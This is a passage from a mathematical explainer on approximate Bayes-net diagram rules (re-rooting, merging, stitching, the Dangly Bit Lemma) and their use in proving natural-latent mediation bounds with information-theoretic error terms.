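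The approximate version needs one more step than the Bookkeeping Theorem, because the conclusion concerns only A, B and Z while the diagram may contain other variables. Suppose P satisfies the whole diagram to within ε, and let Q be the product of P's conditionals. By d-separation, A and B are exactly independent given Z under Q. Now ignore the other variables. By the chain rule for KL divergence, with W standing for all the ignored variables,

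DKL( P[A,B,Z,W] || Q[A,B,Z,W] ) = DKL( P[A,B,Z] || Q[A,B,Z] ) + E[ DKL( P[W | A,B,Z] || Q[W | A,B,Z] ) ]

The last term cannot be negative, so ignoring variables never increases the KL divergence. P[A,B,Z] is therefore within ε of Q[A,B,Z], which satisfies the diagram A ← Z → B exactly. By Factorization Transfer, P satisfies the diagram to within ε, which means I(A;B|Z) ≤ ε.

The result predates the diagram rules. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021) proves that the conditional mutual information is at most the sum of the errors in the independences used to build the network, which are those of each variable from its earlier non-parents given its parents. That sum is exactly the KL divergence that Wentworth and Lorell use. Kenig later simplified the proof.

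We can often get a smaller bound than the total error. A variable with no children contributes only its own term, so we can remove it from the diagram and drop that term. This may leave another variable with no children, and we can repeat the step until only A, B, Z and their ancestors remain. For rain and sprinkler given season, this removes slippery and then wet. The only remaining term is I(Sprinkler;Rain|Season), so even a very inaccurate model of when people slip would not affect this independence.

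### Moving the root of a chain or tree

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Its diagram is X1 → X2 → ... → Xn, with X1 as the root. The Re-Rooting Rule lets us make any other variable the root, with all arrows pointing away from it, without changing the error.

For four variables, the original diagram stands for

P[X1] P[X2 | X1] P[X3 | X2] P[X4 | X3]

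The two factors on the left multiply to P[X1, X2], and so do P[X2] and P[X1 | X2]. Replacing one pair with the other gives

P[X1 | X2] P[X2] P[X3 | X2] P[X4 | X3]

which is the factorization of X1 ← X2 → X3 → X4. The same substitution on X2 and X3 moves the root another step. At no point did we assume that P satisfies the chain. The two products are the same function for any P, so the KL divergence from P to each of them is the same.

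The argument extends to a tree, in which every variable except the root has exactly one parent. When we move the root to one of its children, only the arrow between them turns round, and the same substitution applies. The error of a tree also has a form that contains no directions at all:

ε = Σ H(Xi) − Σ I(Xi;Xj) − H(X1, ..., Xn)

where the middle sum runs over the pairs that have an arrow between them. Mutual information is symmetric, so the choice of root cannot matter. The mediation diagram is a tree with the latent at its root, so in a proof we can replace X1 ← Λ → X2 with X1 → Λ → X2 whenever an arrow from an observable is more convenient.

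Wentworth and Lorell explain the rule with a widget on a four-step assembly line, where Xi is the widget's state after step i. Suppose that each step introduces a flaw with probability 0.1 if the widget has none so far, and that no later step repairs a flaw. The widget is then flawed with probability 0.1 after step 1, 0.19 after step 2 and 0.271 after step 3.

We can simulate this line starting from step 3. We first decide whether the widget is flawed after step 3, which has probability 0.271. If it is, it was already flawed after step 2 with probability 0.19/0.271, or about 0.70. If it was flawed after step 2, it was already flawed after step 1 with probability 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. We then go forward to step 4, where a flawed widget stays flawed and a sound one becomes flawed with probability 0.1. Both orders give the same probability that the flaw first appears at step 2. Going forward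 from step 1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.09, and starting from step 3, it is 0.271 × (0.19/0.271) × (0.09/0.19) × 1 = 0.09. As with the coin and its flips, the reversed arrows describe the distribution but not the physical causes.

Wentworth and Lorell note that the chain leaves out shared causes of error, such as a day of intermittent power cuts. Take a part that is equally likely to start on the left or the right of its mark, and suppose each of the next three steps moves it to the other side with probability 0.05, or 0.5 on the one day in ten when the power is unreliable. A change of sides is evidence of unreliable power, which makes another change more likely, so the part's earlier positions help predict its next one even when we know its current position. The chain's error is about 0.062 bits, whichever of the four steps we use as the root.

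### The reordering rule that failed

A complete subgraph is a set of variables with an arrow between every two of them. The 2023 post included a false rule that reordering the variables within a complete subgraph never increases the error, as long as no loops appear. The rule seems reasonable because the chain rule works in any order.

Let A, B and C be three copies of one fair bit. The chain A → B → C holds exactly, because its product gives probability 1/2 to all zeros and 1/2 to all ones. B and C are joined by an arrow, so they form a complete subgraph with two nodes, and the rule allows us to reverse the arrow. This gives the collider A → B ← C, whose product is P[A] P[C] P[B | A, C]. That product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 for all zeros and for all ones, where the true probability is 1/2. The log-ratio is 1 bit in both cases, so the error rises from 0 to 1 bit. A and C are independent given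 B, as the chain requires, but the collider requires them to be independent without conditioning on B, and they are not.

Reversing an arrow in a collider can also increase the error. If A and C are independent fair bits and B records whether they differ, A → B ← C holds exactly. Reversing A → B gives A ← B ← C, whose error is I(A;C|B), again 1 bit.

The mistake was discovered after a reader used the rule to try to prove a theorem about latents from fewer assumptions than Wentworth and Lorell had needed. Wentworth found a counterexample to the theorem and traced the failure to a reordering step. The corrected version of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* requires that no arrows enter the complete subgraph from outside. Wentworth says that this is enough for the post's main example, but that he has not worked out the most general version.

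Under the corrected condition, no arrows enter the subgraph, so the factors for its variables multiply to their joint distribution. By the chain rule, any order of these variables gives the same joint distribution, and the factors for all the other variables stay the same. In the example with three copies, the arrow from A enters the subgraph {B, C}, so the condition fails. No arrows enter the subgraph {A, B}, so reversing A → B is safe and gives the fork A ← B → C, one of the re-rootings of the chain.

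*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) explains the condition. It shows that two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders. A collider is uncoupled if its two parents have no arrow between them. The paper's opening example uses the two chains, the fork and the collider over three variables. All four diagrams have the same links, but only the last has an uncoupled collider, so the chains and the fork are equivalent to each other but not to the collider.

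Every complete diagram over three variables contains a collider, and reordering the variables can change which variable it is. The complete diagrams are still all equivalent, because the collider's parents always have an arrow between them, so the collider is never uncoupled.

The corrected rule is safe by this criterion. Reordering keeps the same links. If no arrows enter the complete subgraph from outside, any two parents of a variable in it are also in it, so an arrow joins them. The subgraph therefore has no uncoupled colliders before or after the change. Variables outside the subgraph keep the same parents, so their uncoupled colliders don't change either. When an arrow enters from outside, as the arrow from A does, reordering can create or remove an uncoupled collider.

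Chickering's paper supplies a more general condition, one arrow at a time. An arrow X → Y is covered if the parents of Y are exactly X and the parents of X. Writing Z for the parents of X, the factors for a covered arrow satisfy

P[X | Z] P[Y | X, Z] = P[X, Y | Z] = P[Y | Z] P[X | Y, Z]

so reversing the arrow leaves the product, and therefore the error, unchanged for every P. Chickering proves that reversing an arrow that is not covered always creates a loop or gives a diagram that is not equivalent. He also proves that we can turn any diagram into any equivalent one by reversing covered arrows one at a time, with as many reversals as there are arrows that differ. Re-rooting is a special case, because the root of a tree has no parents and each of its children has no other parent.

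If an arrow is not covered, we can sometimes add arrows until it is. To reverse X3 → X4 in the chain of four variables, we first add X2 → X4. The parents of X4 are then X2 and X3, so the arrow from X3 is covered and we can reverse it. The new diagram no longer implies that X4 is independent of X2 given X3, but it still implies that X1 is independent of the last two variables given X2. For the three copies of a bit, we also add A → C before the reversal, but this makes the diagram complete, so it no longer implies any independence.

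If one diagram implies another over the same variables, we can turn the first into the second using only two moves, adding arrows and reversing covered ones, without ever creating a loop. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) calls this the Chickering-Meek theorem. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (2022) restates a bound of r + 2m on the number of moves, where r is the number of arrows that point the opposite way in the target and m is the number of the target's links that the starting diagram lacks. The Chickering-Meek theorem gives a second proof of the Bookkeeping Theorem, since each covered reversal leaves the error unchanged and each added arrow lowers it by a conditional mutual information, which may be zero. No such list of moves is known to be complete for proofs that start from several diagrams.

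## How are several diagrams combined, and how do their errors add?

A proof usually starts from several diagrams. To explain how the rules relate to causal discovery, Wentworth imagined two groups of scientists who experiment on the same system and find that different diagrams fit it. If the same distribution satisfies both diagrams, we may be able to merge them into one with fewer arrows than either, which is therefore a stronger claim.

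The Frankenstein Rule merges diagrams one variable at a time. Suppose P satisfies several diagrams over the same variables, and the variables can be put in a single order so that every arrow in every diagram points from an earlier variable to a later one. For each variable, we pick one of the diagrams and copy that variable's incoming arrows from it. P then satisfies the resulting diagram too. If the original diagrams hold to within ε1, ..., εm, the merged diagram holds to within ε1 + ... + εm.

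For example, let X1 be a fair bit, X2 a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability 0.1, and X3 a copy of X2 that is wrong with probability 0.1. One diagram has the arrow X1 → X2 and leaves X3 unconnected, and a second has the arrow X2 → X3 and leaves X1 unconnected. Each diagram omits one dependence, which gives it an error of 0.53 bits. Both diagrams are consistent with the order X1, X2, X3. If we take the arrow into X2 from the first diagram and the arrow into X3 from the second, we get the chain X1 → X2 → X3, which holds exactly. The opposite choices give a diagram with no arrows, whose error is 1.06 bits, the sum of the two errors.

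To prove the rule, list the variables in the common ordering. Every arrow of the merged diagram points forward in this order, so the merged diagram has no loops. By the per-variable split, the error of diagram j is a sum of terms εij, one for each variable Xi:

εij = I(Xi ; earlier non-parents of Xi in diagram j | parents of Xi in diagram j)

Write σ(i) for the diagram that supplies Xi's arrows. In the merged diagram, Xi has the same parents as in diagram σ(i) and the same variables come before it, so its term is also the same. Therefore

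error of the merged diagram = Σi εiσ(i) ≤ Σi Σj εij = Σj εj

The inequality holds because the double sum only adds further terms, none of which can be negative.

The left-hand equality gives a tighter bound. If we know how each diagram's error divides among the variables, we need to count only the terms for the variables whose arrows we copied from that diagram. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* notes that this helps most when there are many diagrams. Suppose a hundred diagrams over a hundred variables each hold to within 0.01 bits, no single term exceeds 0.0002 bits, and we copy one variable's arrows from each diagram. The simple bound is 1 bit, while the tighter one is 0.02 bits. All the terms must come from the common ordering, because changing the order can change a diagram's terms even though its total error stays the same.

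For two diagrams, the equality also shows that the errors of any merge and of the merge with the opposite choices add up to exactly ε1 + ε2. The copied bits are an extreme case, with errors of 0 and 1.06 bits. If we choose the diagram with the smallest term for each variable, the merged diagram's error is no larger than any original diagram's. In a proof, though, what we want to prove usually determines which arrows we keep.

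The rule doesn't require the diagrams to imply the same independences. The post illustrates it with two diagrams over five variables, only one of which implies that X1 and X4 are independent given X5. The other allows X1 and X4 to be dependent but doesn't require it, so a distribution can satisfy both diagrams, although one reader inferred that none could. Throughout the method, diagrams can add claims but never contradict each other.

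Another reader looked for these rules in a 2019 handbook of graphical models and didn't find them. Wentworth replied that he hadn't taken them from elsewhere, but wouldn't be surprised if someone had done it before.

### Why the diagrams need a common ordering

Let X and Y be the same fair bit. Both X → Y and Y → X hold exactly, because each is complete. If we could take X's incoming arrows from X → Y and Y's from Y → X, the combined diagram would have no arrows, so it would hold exactly only if X and Y were independent. Its error is I(X;Y), or 1 bit, even though both original errors are zero. The opposite choices would give each variable an arrow from the other, which forms a loop, so the result wouldn't be a valid diagram.

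The proof fails here because the terms come from different orders. In the diagram Y → X, the term for Y is zero because nothing comes before Y. In a diagram with the order X, Y where Y has no parents, the term for Y is I(Y;X), which is 1 bit.

The diagrams have a common ordering exactly when drawing all their arrows on one set of points creates no loop. If there is a loop, we can often remove it before merging by re-rooting a tree or reversing a covered arrow in one of the diagrams. These changes don't change the error, so they add nothing to the bound. For the single fair bit, reversing the arrow in Y → X makes the two diagrams identical, so merging them gives nothing new.

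### Diagrams over different variables

The Frankenstein Rule also requires every diagram to contain the same variables. The original post didn't state this explicitly, and one reader at first suspected that the rule was wrong after trying to merge two diagrams that each lacked one of the other's variables.

In the earlier example, X and Y are independent fair bits, and Z is their exclusive or (XOR), which records whether they differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, so the diagram over X and Y with no arrows holds exactly, and so does the one over Y and Z. Putting these diagrams together would give a diagram over all three variables with no arrows, whose error is 1 bit.

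In the comments on the post, the reader who had questioned the rule proposed two moves for giving diagrams the same variables. Node introduction adds a new variable last, with an arrow to it from every other variable. A diagram that lacks a variable constrains only the distribution of the others, so it gives us no grounds for leaving out any of these arrows. Node expansion extends the splitting of a merged node to any number of parts, with an arrow between every two of them. Neither move changes the error.

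Node introduction prevents the XOR mistake. We add Z to the diagram over X and Y, with arrows from X and Y into Z. We add X to the diagram over Y and Z, with arrows from Y and Z into X. The first diagram then has an arrow from X to Z and the second has one from Z to X, so they have no common ordering and we cannot merge them.

### Joint independence

Suppose someone rolls three dice. The first roll is independent of the other two taken together, and the same is true of the second roll and of the third. It follows that all three are jointly independent:

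P[X1, X2, X3] = P[X1] P[X2] P[X3]

Some textbooks define joint independence this way, but the conditions look different when written out. For example, one of them is P[X1, X2, X3] = P[X1] P[X2, X3]. They are also stronger than pairwise independence, which the XOR bits satisfy without being jointly independent.

The Joint Independence Rule applies to any number of approximately independent variables. If each Xi has at most εi bits of mutual information with all the others together, then the variables are jointly independent to within ε1 + ... + εn bits.

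The post left the proof as an exercise, which a reader solved with the Frankenstein Rule. For each i, the proof starts with a diagram of two unconnected nodes, one for Xi and one for all the other variables. This diagram's error is the mutual information between the two nodes, which is at most εi. Node expansion then splits up the larger node, with all the new arrows pointing from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. The n diagrams now share the same variables and the ordering X1, ..., Xn. Xi has no incoming arrows in the i-th diagram, so taking each variable's incoming arrows from its own diagram gives a diagram with no arrows. The errors add up to at most ε1 + ... + εn.

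The tighter version of the Frankenstein Rule sums only I(Xi;X1,...,Xi−1), each variable's mutual information with the earlier variables rather than with all the others. The first variable contributes nothing because no variables come before it. Since we can put any variable first, we can always leave the largest εi out of the sum. With two variables this makes the bound exact, whereas the simple sum would count the same mutual information twice.

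Suppose that one time in ten, the person reading the dice reports the first result for all three. Each report has 0.106 bits of mutual information with the other two. The simple bound on the error of joint independence adds these three terms to get 0.318 bits, and leaving one out lowers it to 0.212. The actual error is 0.138 bits, with 0.032 from the second report and 0.106 from the third. For n copies of one fair bit, each copy has 1 bit of mutual information with the rest, and the error is n − 1 bits. This equals the bound with one term left out, so we cannot improve on that bound without further information about the variables.

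The rule also has a conditional version. If each Xi has at most εi bits of mutual information with the others given Y, then the variables are jointly independent given Y to within the sum of the εi. To prove this, we start from the diagrams Xi ← Y → (all the others), expand the larger node as before, and put Y first in the common ordering. We then copy a single arrow into each Xi, from Y, which gives the mediation diagram with Y as the latent.

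We can therefore establish mediation by leaving out one observable at a time, but the bound can be very loose. When Y is the exact number of heads in a thousand flips of a fair coin, each εi is about 0.999 bits, so the bound is about 999 bits, while the actual mediation error is only about 5.3 bits. Given Y, most flips carry very little information about the earlier ones, even though Y and all the other flips together fully determine each flip.

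### Stitching models together

A common reason to combine diagrams over different variables is that different people have modelled different parts of a system. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of one model of the inside of a control system and another of its environment, where both models include the sensors and actuators that connect the system to the environment.

Let Y stand for the variables that both models contain, X for those only in the left model, and Z for those only in the right model. The Stitching Rule joins the two diagrams under three conditions:

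- Y separates X from Z, meaning that X and Z are independent given Y. The diagram for this condition is X ← Y → Z.
- No single Y variable has both an X variable as a parent in the left diagram and a Z variable as a parent in the right diagram.
- The two diagrams have a common ordering of all the variables.

In the stitched diagram, the X variables keep their parents from the left diagram and the Z variables keep theirs from the right. A Y variable with an X parent takes its parents from the left diagram, and one with a Z parent takes them from the right. Any other Y variable can take its parents from either. If the left, right and separating diagrams hold to within εleft, εright and εsep respectively, the stitched diagram holds to within εleft + εright + εsep.

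A thermostat can appear in two different diagrams. The engineer who built it draws sensor → state → switch, where "state" is the internal state of the controller and "switch" records whether the heater is on. Someone who models the house draws weather → room → sensor → switch, along with arrows from weather, room and switch to the room's temperature an hour later. Both diagrams include the sensor and the switch, but the house diagram represents the controller only as an arrow from sensor to switch, without its internal state.

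The sensor takes its parent, the room, from the house diagram because it has no parents in the engineer's. The switch takes its parent, the controller's state, from the engineer's diagram. The stitched diagram is weather → room → sensor → state → switch, with the same three arrows into the later temperature. The path through the controller's state replaces the direct arrow from sensor to switch.

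Separation requires that someone who knows the sensor and the switch can learn nothing more about the house from the controller's state. If the controller had an internal clock, this would hold only approximately. Nights are colder, so the clock would give some information about the weather that the sensor and switch do not.

To prove the bound, let L be the product of factors for the left diagram, R the product for the right diagram, and S the product for the stitched diagram. S contains L's factors for the X variables and R's factors for the Z variables. L and R each have a factor for every Y variable, and S uses one of the two. Let T be the product of the unused factors, so that

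L × R = S × T

An unused factor is never conditioned on an X or Z variable. If a Y variable has an X or Z parent in one diagram, it takes its parents from that diagram, and its unused factor comes from the other diagram, where it has only Y parents. T therefore has one factor for each Y variable, conditioned only on Y variables that come earlier in the common ordering, so T is a probability distribution over Y.

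Each of the three errors is an average of a log-ratio under P:

εleft = E[ log( P[X,Y] / L ) ]

εright = E[ log( P[Y,Z] / R ) ]

εsep = E[ log( P[X,Y,Z] P[Y] / ( P[X,Y] P[Y,Z] ) ) ]

(Here each ε is the exact error.) When we add them, P[X,Y] and P[Y,Z] cancel, and we can replace L × R with S × T:

εleft + εright + εsep = E[ log( P[X,Y,Z] / S ) ] + E[ log( P[Y] / T ) ]

The first average on the right is the error of the stitched diagram. The second is the KL divergence from P[Y] to T, which cannot be negative, so the stitched diagram's error is at most the sum of the three errors.

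By the same equation, the stitched error equals the sum for the thermostat, because T is P[sensor] P[switch | sensor], which is the distribution of the two shared variables. The bound is loose when both diagrams misrepresent the distribution of Y in the same way. Suppose the shared variables are two flips of a coin from the bag, and both diagrams omit the arrow between them but are otherwise exact. Each diagram's error includes the 0.046 bits of mutual information between the flips, so the sum counts them twice, while the stitched diagram's error includes them once.

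The XOR bits show why the separating condition is necessary. Both starting diagrams hold exactly and the other two conditions hold, but the stitched diagram with no arrows has an error of 1 bit. Once Y is known, X determines Z, so I(X;Z|Y) is 1 bit and the bound of 0 + 0 + 1 equals the actual error. Wentworth gave this kind of three-variable interaction as the reason for the condition.

The restriction on parents matters even when separation holds. Let X, Y and Z be three copies of one fair bit. Both X → Y and Z → Y hold exactly, and Y separates X from Z. If Y takes its parents from the left diagram, we get X → Y with Z unconnected, which has an error of 1 bit. Keeping both arrows gives the collider X → Y ← Z, which has the same error. The rule forbids this case because Y has parent X in the left diagram and parent Z in the right. Reversing the arrow in the right diagram and stitching X →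 Y to Y → Z avoids the problem.

### Can merging replace stitching?

The reader who proposed node introduction and node expansion also suggested that the two make the Stitching Rule unnecessary, because the Frankenstein Rule could be used instead. The derivation is short enough to write out in full for one four-variable case.

The left diagram is Y1 ← X → Y2 and the right diagram is Y2 → Y1 → Z. We also assume that Y1 and Y2 together separate X from Z. The Stitching Rule gives Y2 ← X → Y1 → Z, and we can reach the same diagram as follows.

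1. Introduce X into the right diagram, with arrows from Y1, Y2 and Z. The error is still εright.
2. Expand the separating diagram, with an arrow from Y2 to Y1 and arrows from both of them to X and to Z. The error is still εsep.
3. Merge these two diagrams in the order Y2, Y1, Z, X. Copy X's arrows from the separating diagram and all the others from the right diagram. X now has arrows only from Y1 and Y2, and the error is at most εright + εsep.
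4. X, Y1 and Y2 now form a complete subgraph with no arrows entering from outside, so the corrected reordering rule lets us put X first at no cost.
5. Introduce Z into the left diagram, with arrows from X, Y1 and Y2. Merge it with the diagram from step 4 in the order X, Y2, Y1, Z, copying the arrows into Y1 and Y2 from the left diagram and the arrow into Z from the other.

The final error is at most εleft + εright + εsep, the same bound as before. Without the separating diagram, X would keep an arrow from Z after step 3. That arrow would enter the subgraph from outside, so we could not reorder the subgraph.

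The reader only sketched the general argument and did not finish the cases where X and Z variables alternate in the common ordering. The thermostat is one of these cases, because the weather and the room come before the controller's state and the later temperature comes after it. Merging still works there if we re-root the chain from weather to sensor so that it starts at the sensor, and then restore it at the end. It remains open whether a similar step always exists, but the Stitching Rule doesn't depend on this because it has its own proof.

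Vanessa Kosoy asked more generally whether such rules can be completely classified. If a fixed set of basic moves generated every valid inference from several diagrams to another, with a suitable limit on the number of moves needed, she expected that deciding whether an inference is valid would be in NP. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer, but may not be able to find one quickly. Kosoy also asked whether the rules follow from category theory, a general theory of composition that has its own diagrams for random processes. A commenter called Lorxus, who had worked on this, replied that the Joint Independence Rule follows as a short lemma, but that the Frankenstein and Stitching Rules probably do not follow from the usual axioms and would have to be assumed.

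### Attaching a copy of a nearly determined variable

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell omit the Stitching Rule and use a simpler result, the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose X determines Y to within ε, so that the diagram Y ← X → Y holds to within ε. Suppose also that some diagram D that contains X holds to within ε'. We can then add a copy of Y to D, with a single arrow from X to the copy, and the new diagram holds to within ε + ε'. The new copy, the "dangly bit", has no outgoing arrows, and D may already contain other copies of Y.

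For the proof, let Z stand for all the variables in D other than X, and let Q[X,Z] be D's product of factors. The new diagram's product is Q[X,Z] P[Y|X]. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

DKL( P[X,Y,Z] || Q[X,Z] P[Y|X] ) = DKL( P[X,Z] || Q[X,Z] ) + I(Y;Z|X)

The first term on the right is the error of D, which is at most ε'. The other term is at most H(Y|X), the error of the diagram Y ← X → Y, so it is at most ε.

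The new copy actually adds I(Y;Z|X) to the error, an amount that depends on the rest of the diagram. In the earlier example, Λ is a fair bit with two noisy copies, X1 and X2, and H(Λ|X1) is 0.469 bits. The diagram X1 → X2 is complete, so its error is zero. Attaching Λ to X1 gives X2 ← X1 → Λ, with an error of 0.211 bits, less than half the lemma's bound. The diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 also holds exactly, but it already contains Λ, so attaching another copy to X1 adds the full 0.469 bits. The new diagram treats the copy as independent of the original Λ given X1, although the two are always equal.

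The lemma is also a special case of stitching, in which we join D to the diagram X → Y with X as the only shared variable. The separating condition is then that Y is independent of the rest of D given X, and its error is I(Y;Z|X). In general we would have to assume this condition separately, but when X nearly determines Y, the error is small whatever the other variables are, because it is at most H(Y|X). The deterministic redundancy condition in the 2025 paper therefore removes the need for a separate assumption about how one agent's latent relates to the other's.

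We can apply the lemma repeatedly, and the increases in error add up. If X1 and X2 each nearly determine Y, attaching one copy of Y to X1 and another to X2 increases the error by at most H(Y|X1) + H(Y|X2).

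## How does an exact natural-latent proof become an approximate one?

Two people model the same observables, together called X, with different latents. One uses Λ, which mediates between the observables, and the other uses Λ', which is redundant in the weak, stochastic sense. In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under one further condition, Λ mediates between Λ' and X, meaning that once we know Λ, Λ' gives no further information about X.

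For two observables, Λ can be pictured as a pipe between X1 and X2. Anything X1 and X2 have in common must have come through the pipe. Information about Λ' is available at both ends, so it must also have come through the pipe, and we should be able to find it in Λ.

The further condition is that the two latents are independent given X (Λ ← X → Λ'). Without it, the pipe picture can fail. Let X1, X2 and R be independent fair coin flips, let Λ be R, and let Λ' record whether R and X1 differ. The observables are independent given R, so R mediates between them. Λ' is also redundant, trivially, because X1 and X2 give no information about it without R. But anyone who knows R can work out X1 from Λ', so I(Λ';X|Λ) is 1 bit. A reader tried to do without the independence condition by using the faulty rule for reordering complete subgraphs.

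### The exact proof

With two observables, the proof starts from the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, the redundancy diagrams X1 → X2 → Λ' and X2 → X1 → Λ', and the independence diagram Λ ← X → Λ'.

1. Stitch X1 ← Λ → X2 to X1 → X2 → Λ'. The diagrams share X1 and X2, which separate Λ from Λ' by the independence condition. X1 and X2 take their parent from the mediation diagram, and Λ' takes its parent from the redundancy diagram. The result is X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'.
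2. Add the arrow Λ → Λ'. Now Λ, X2 and Λ' form a complete subgraph that no arrow enters from outside, so we can reorder it to put Λ' first and Λ second. Λ' then has arrows to Λ and X2, and Λ has arrows to X1 and X2. There is no arrow from Λ' to X1.
3. Repeat the first two steps with X1 and X2 exchanged, which gives a diagram with no arrow from Λ' to X2. Both diagrams fit the order Λ', Λ, X1, X2, so we can merge them by the Frankenstein Rule. Copy the arrows into X1 from the diagram that lacks Λ' → X1, and the arrows into X2 from the one that lacks Λ' → X2. The only arrow that leaves Λ' now goes to Λ, and Λ has arrows to both observables.
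4. Merge X1 and X2 into one node, which gives Λ' → Λ → X.

With n observables, we build one diagram for each Xi. The second step puts Λ, Λ' and all the observables except Xi into the complete subgraph and adds the arrows it needs, so Xi keeps Λ as its only parent. The third step merges n diagrams instead of two.

### The same proof with errors

Each starting diagram now has an error, and we can write all four as conditional mutual informations:

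εmed = I(X1;X2|Λ)

ε1 = I(Λ';X2|X1)

ε2 = I(Λ';X1|X2)

εind = I(Λ;Λ'|X)

The first stitching uses the redundancy diagram X1 → X2 → Λ', so its result holds to within εmed + ε2 + εind. Adding an arrow and reordering the subgraph cost nothing. The diagram with X1 and X2 exchanged holds to within εmed + ε1 + εind. The Frankenstein Rule adds these two bounds together, and merging the observables into one node costs nothing, so

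I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ 2εmed + ε1 + ε2 + 2εind

If one number bounds both redundancy errors, this bound is twice the sum of the mediation, redundancy and independence errors, the same bound that Wentworth and Lorell give in a March 2025 version of their paper. The approximate proof uses the same steps as the exact one, and we only had to check how each rule affects the error.

We can save one εmed at the last step. Before we merge the observables, the diagram also implies that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. In the order Λ', Λ, X1, X2, its error is

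I(X1;Λ'|Λ) + I(X2;Λ',X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X|Λ)

by the chain rule. The final diagram Λ' → Λ → X no longer makes the mediation claim, so its error is smaller by exactly I(X1;X2|Λ). This gives

I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + 2·I(Λ;Λ'|X)

The chain rule also proves this directly, which is a useful check on the diagrams. First split the left side:

I(Λ';X|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|Λ,X1)

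To bound the last term, we use the fact that moving Λ from the condition to the side of X2 cannot lower the mutual information:

I(Λ';X2|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ';X2,Λ|X1) = I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X)

For the other term, we add X2 to the side of Λ' and expand:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2)

The last term is at most I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ;Λ'|X), by the same argument as before with X1 and X2 exchanged. Adding everything up gives the bound. The independence error appears twice because we use the condition once to show that Λ' gives no information about X1, and again to show that it gives none about X2.

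For n observables, merging n diagrams counts the mediation and independence errors n times each. The last step again subtracts one mediation error, so the bound is (n − 1)·εmed + n·εind plus the n redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell call this scaling "somewhat unimpressive". They suggest instead requiring the latent to be redundant across two halves of the system, so that the bound for two observables applies.

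### Redrawing a latent given all the observables

We can always make the independence error zero, unlike the other errors. To do so, we replace the value of the latent Λ' that interests us with a new one drawn from P[Λ'|X], using randomness independent of Λ and everything else. The draw must depend on all the observables.

The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, namely P[X] P[Λ'|X]. The mediation and redundancy errors depend only on this joint distribution, so they don't change. Given X, the new latent is independent of Λ by construction, so εind is zero. Redrawing either latent alone is enough, since its fresh randomness makes the two independent given X.

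In the example of the bag with two coins, the redrawn coin after two heads is coin A with probability 9/10, whichever coin the person actually holds. The redrawn coin and the flips have the same joint distribution as the actual coin and the flips, but the redrawn coin differs from the actual one 30% of the time overall. They differ 18% of the time when the flips match and half the time when they don't.

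In the example with R, redrawing replaces Λ' with a new fair coin flip that is independent of everything. R and the new flip together give no information about X1, so the theorem's conclusion now holds for the new latent. The original Λ' still violates it. Redrawing removes any information Λ' shared with the rest of the world beyond what X provides.

This loss is often small. For the gas, Wentworth and Lorell describe the redrawn latent as the pressure and temperature estimated from the two chunks alone. For the die, it is a bias drawn from the posterior distribution given the rolls. If X determines Λ', redrawing returns the same value and nothing is lost. If X nearly determines Λ', we don't need to redraw, since I(Λ;Λ'|X) is at most H(Λ'|X).

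Redrawing also makes it easy to include more of the world. Let Z be any other variables, such as all the gas outside the two chunks. By the chain rule,

I(Λ';X,Z|Λ) = I(Λ';X|Λ) + I(Λ';Z|Λ,X)

For a redrawn Λ', the last term is zero. So if Λ' adds almost no information about the two chunks once we know Λ, it also adds almost none about the rest of the gas.

### When each observable determines the latent

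By re-rooting, the conclusion Λ' → Λ → X is equivalent to Λ' ← Λ ← X, so someone who knows Λ can draw a value of Λ' from P[Λ'|Λ], and that value will have the right joint distribution with X. In this sense, Λ' is a stochastic function of Λ, but Λ may not determine the value of Λ'.

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem with the stronger conclusion, which they call Mediator Determines Redund. Suppose that Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and that each of them determines Λ' on its own. Then Λ determines Λ'. In the approximate case,

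H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

The diagram proof is short. We start with X1 ← Λ → X2. By the Dangly Bit Lemma, we can attach one copy of Λ' to X1 at a cost of at most H(Λ'|X1), and another to X2 at a cost of at most H(Λ'|X2). This gives

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

The only path between the copies of Λ' runs through Λ, so by d-separation the error of Λ' ← Λ → Λ' is at most the error of the whole diagram. Because both ends of Λ' ← Λ → Λ' are the same variable, its error equals H(Λ'|Λ). When the three starting errors are zero, H(Λ'|Λ) is also zero, and the proof reduces to the exact one.

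The chain rule gives the same bound:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ'|X1). The other term is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2), as in the proof for stochastic redundancy. I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) is in turn at most H(Λ'|X2).

The deterministic theorem allows the latents to depend on each other in any way given X, because when X1 nearly determines Λ', nothing else can provide much more information about Λ'. The example with R doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because Λ' is not a deterministic redund. X1 alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether R and X1 differ.

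The deterministic bound also doesn't grow with the number of observables. The proof uses only two of them, and the mediation error between any two is at most the error for the full set. We can therefore choose the two that give the smallest bound.

In return, we have to assume more about Λ'. To see how much more, we can write each deterministic redundancy error as a stochastic one plus H(Λ'|X). For two observables, the deterministic bound becomes

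H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + 2·H(Λ'|X)

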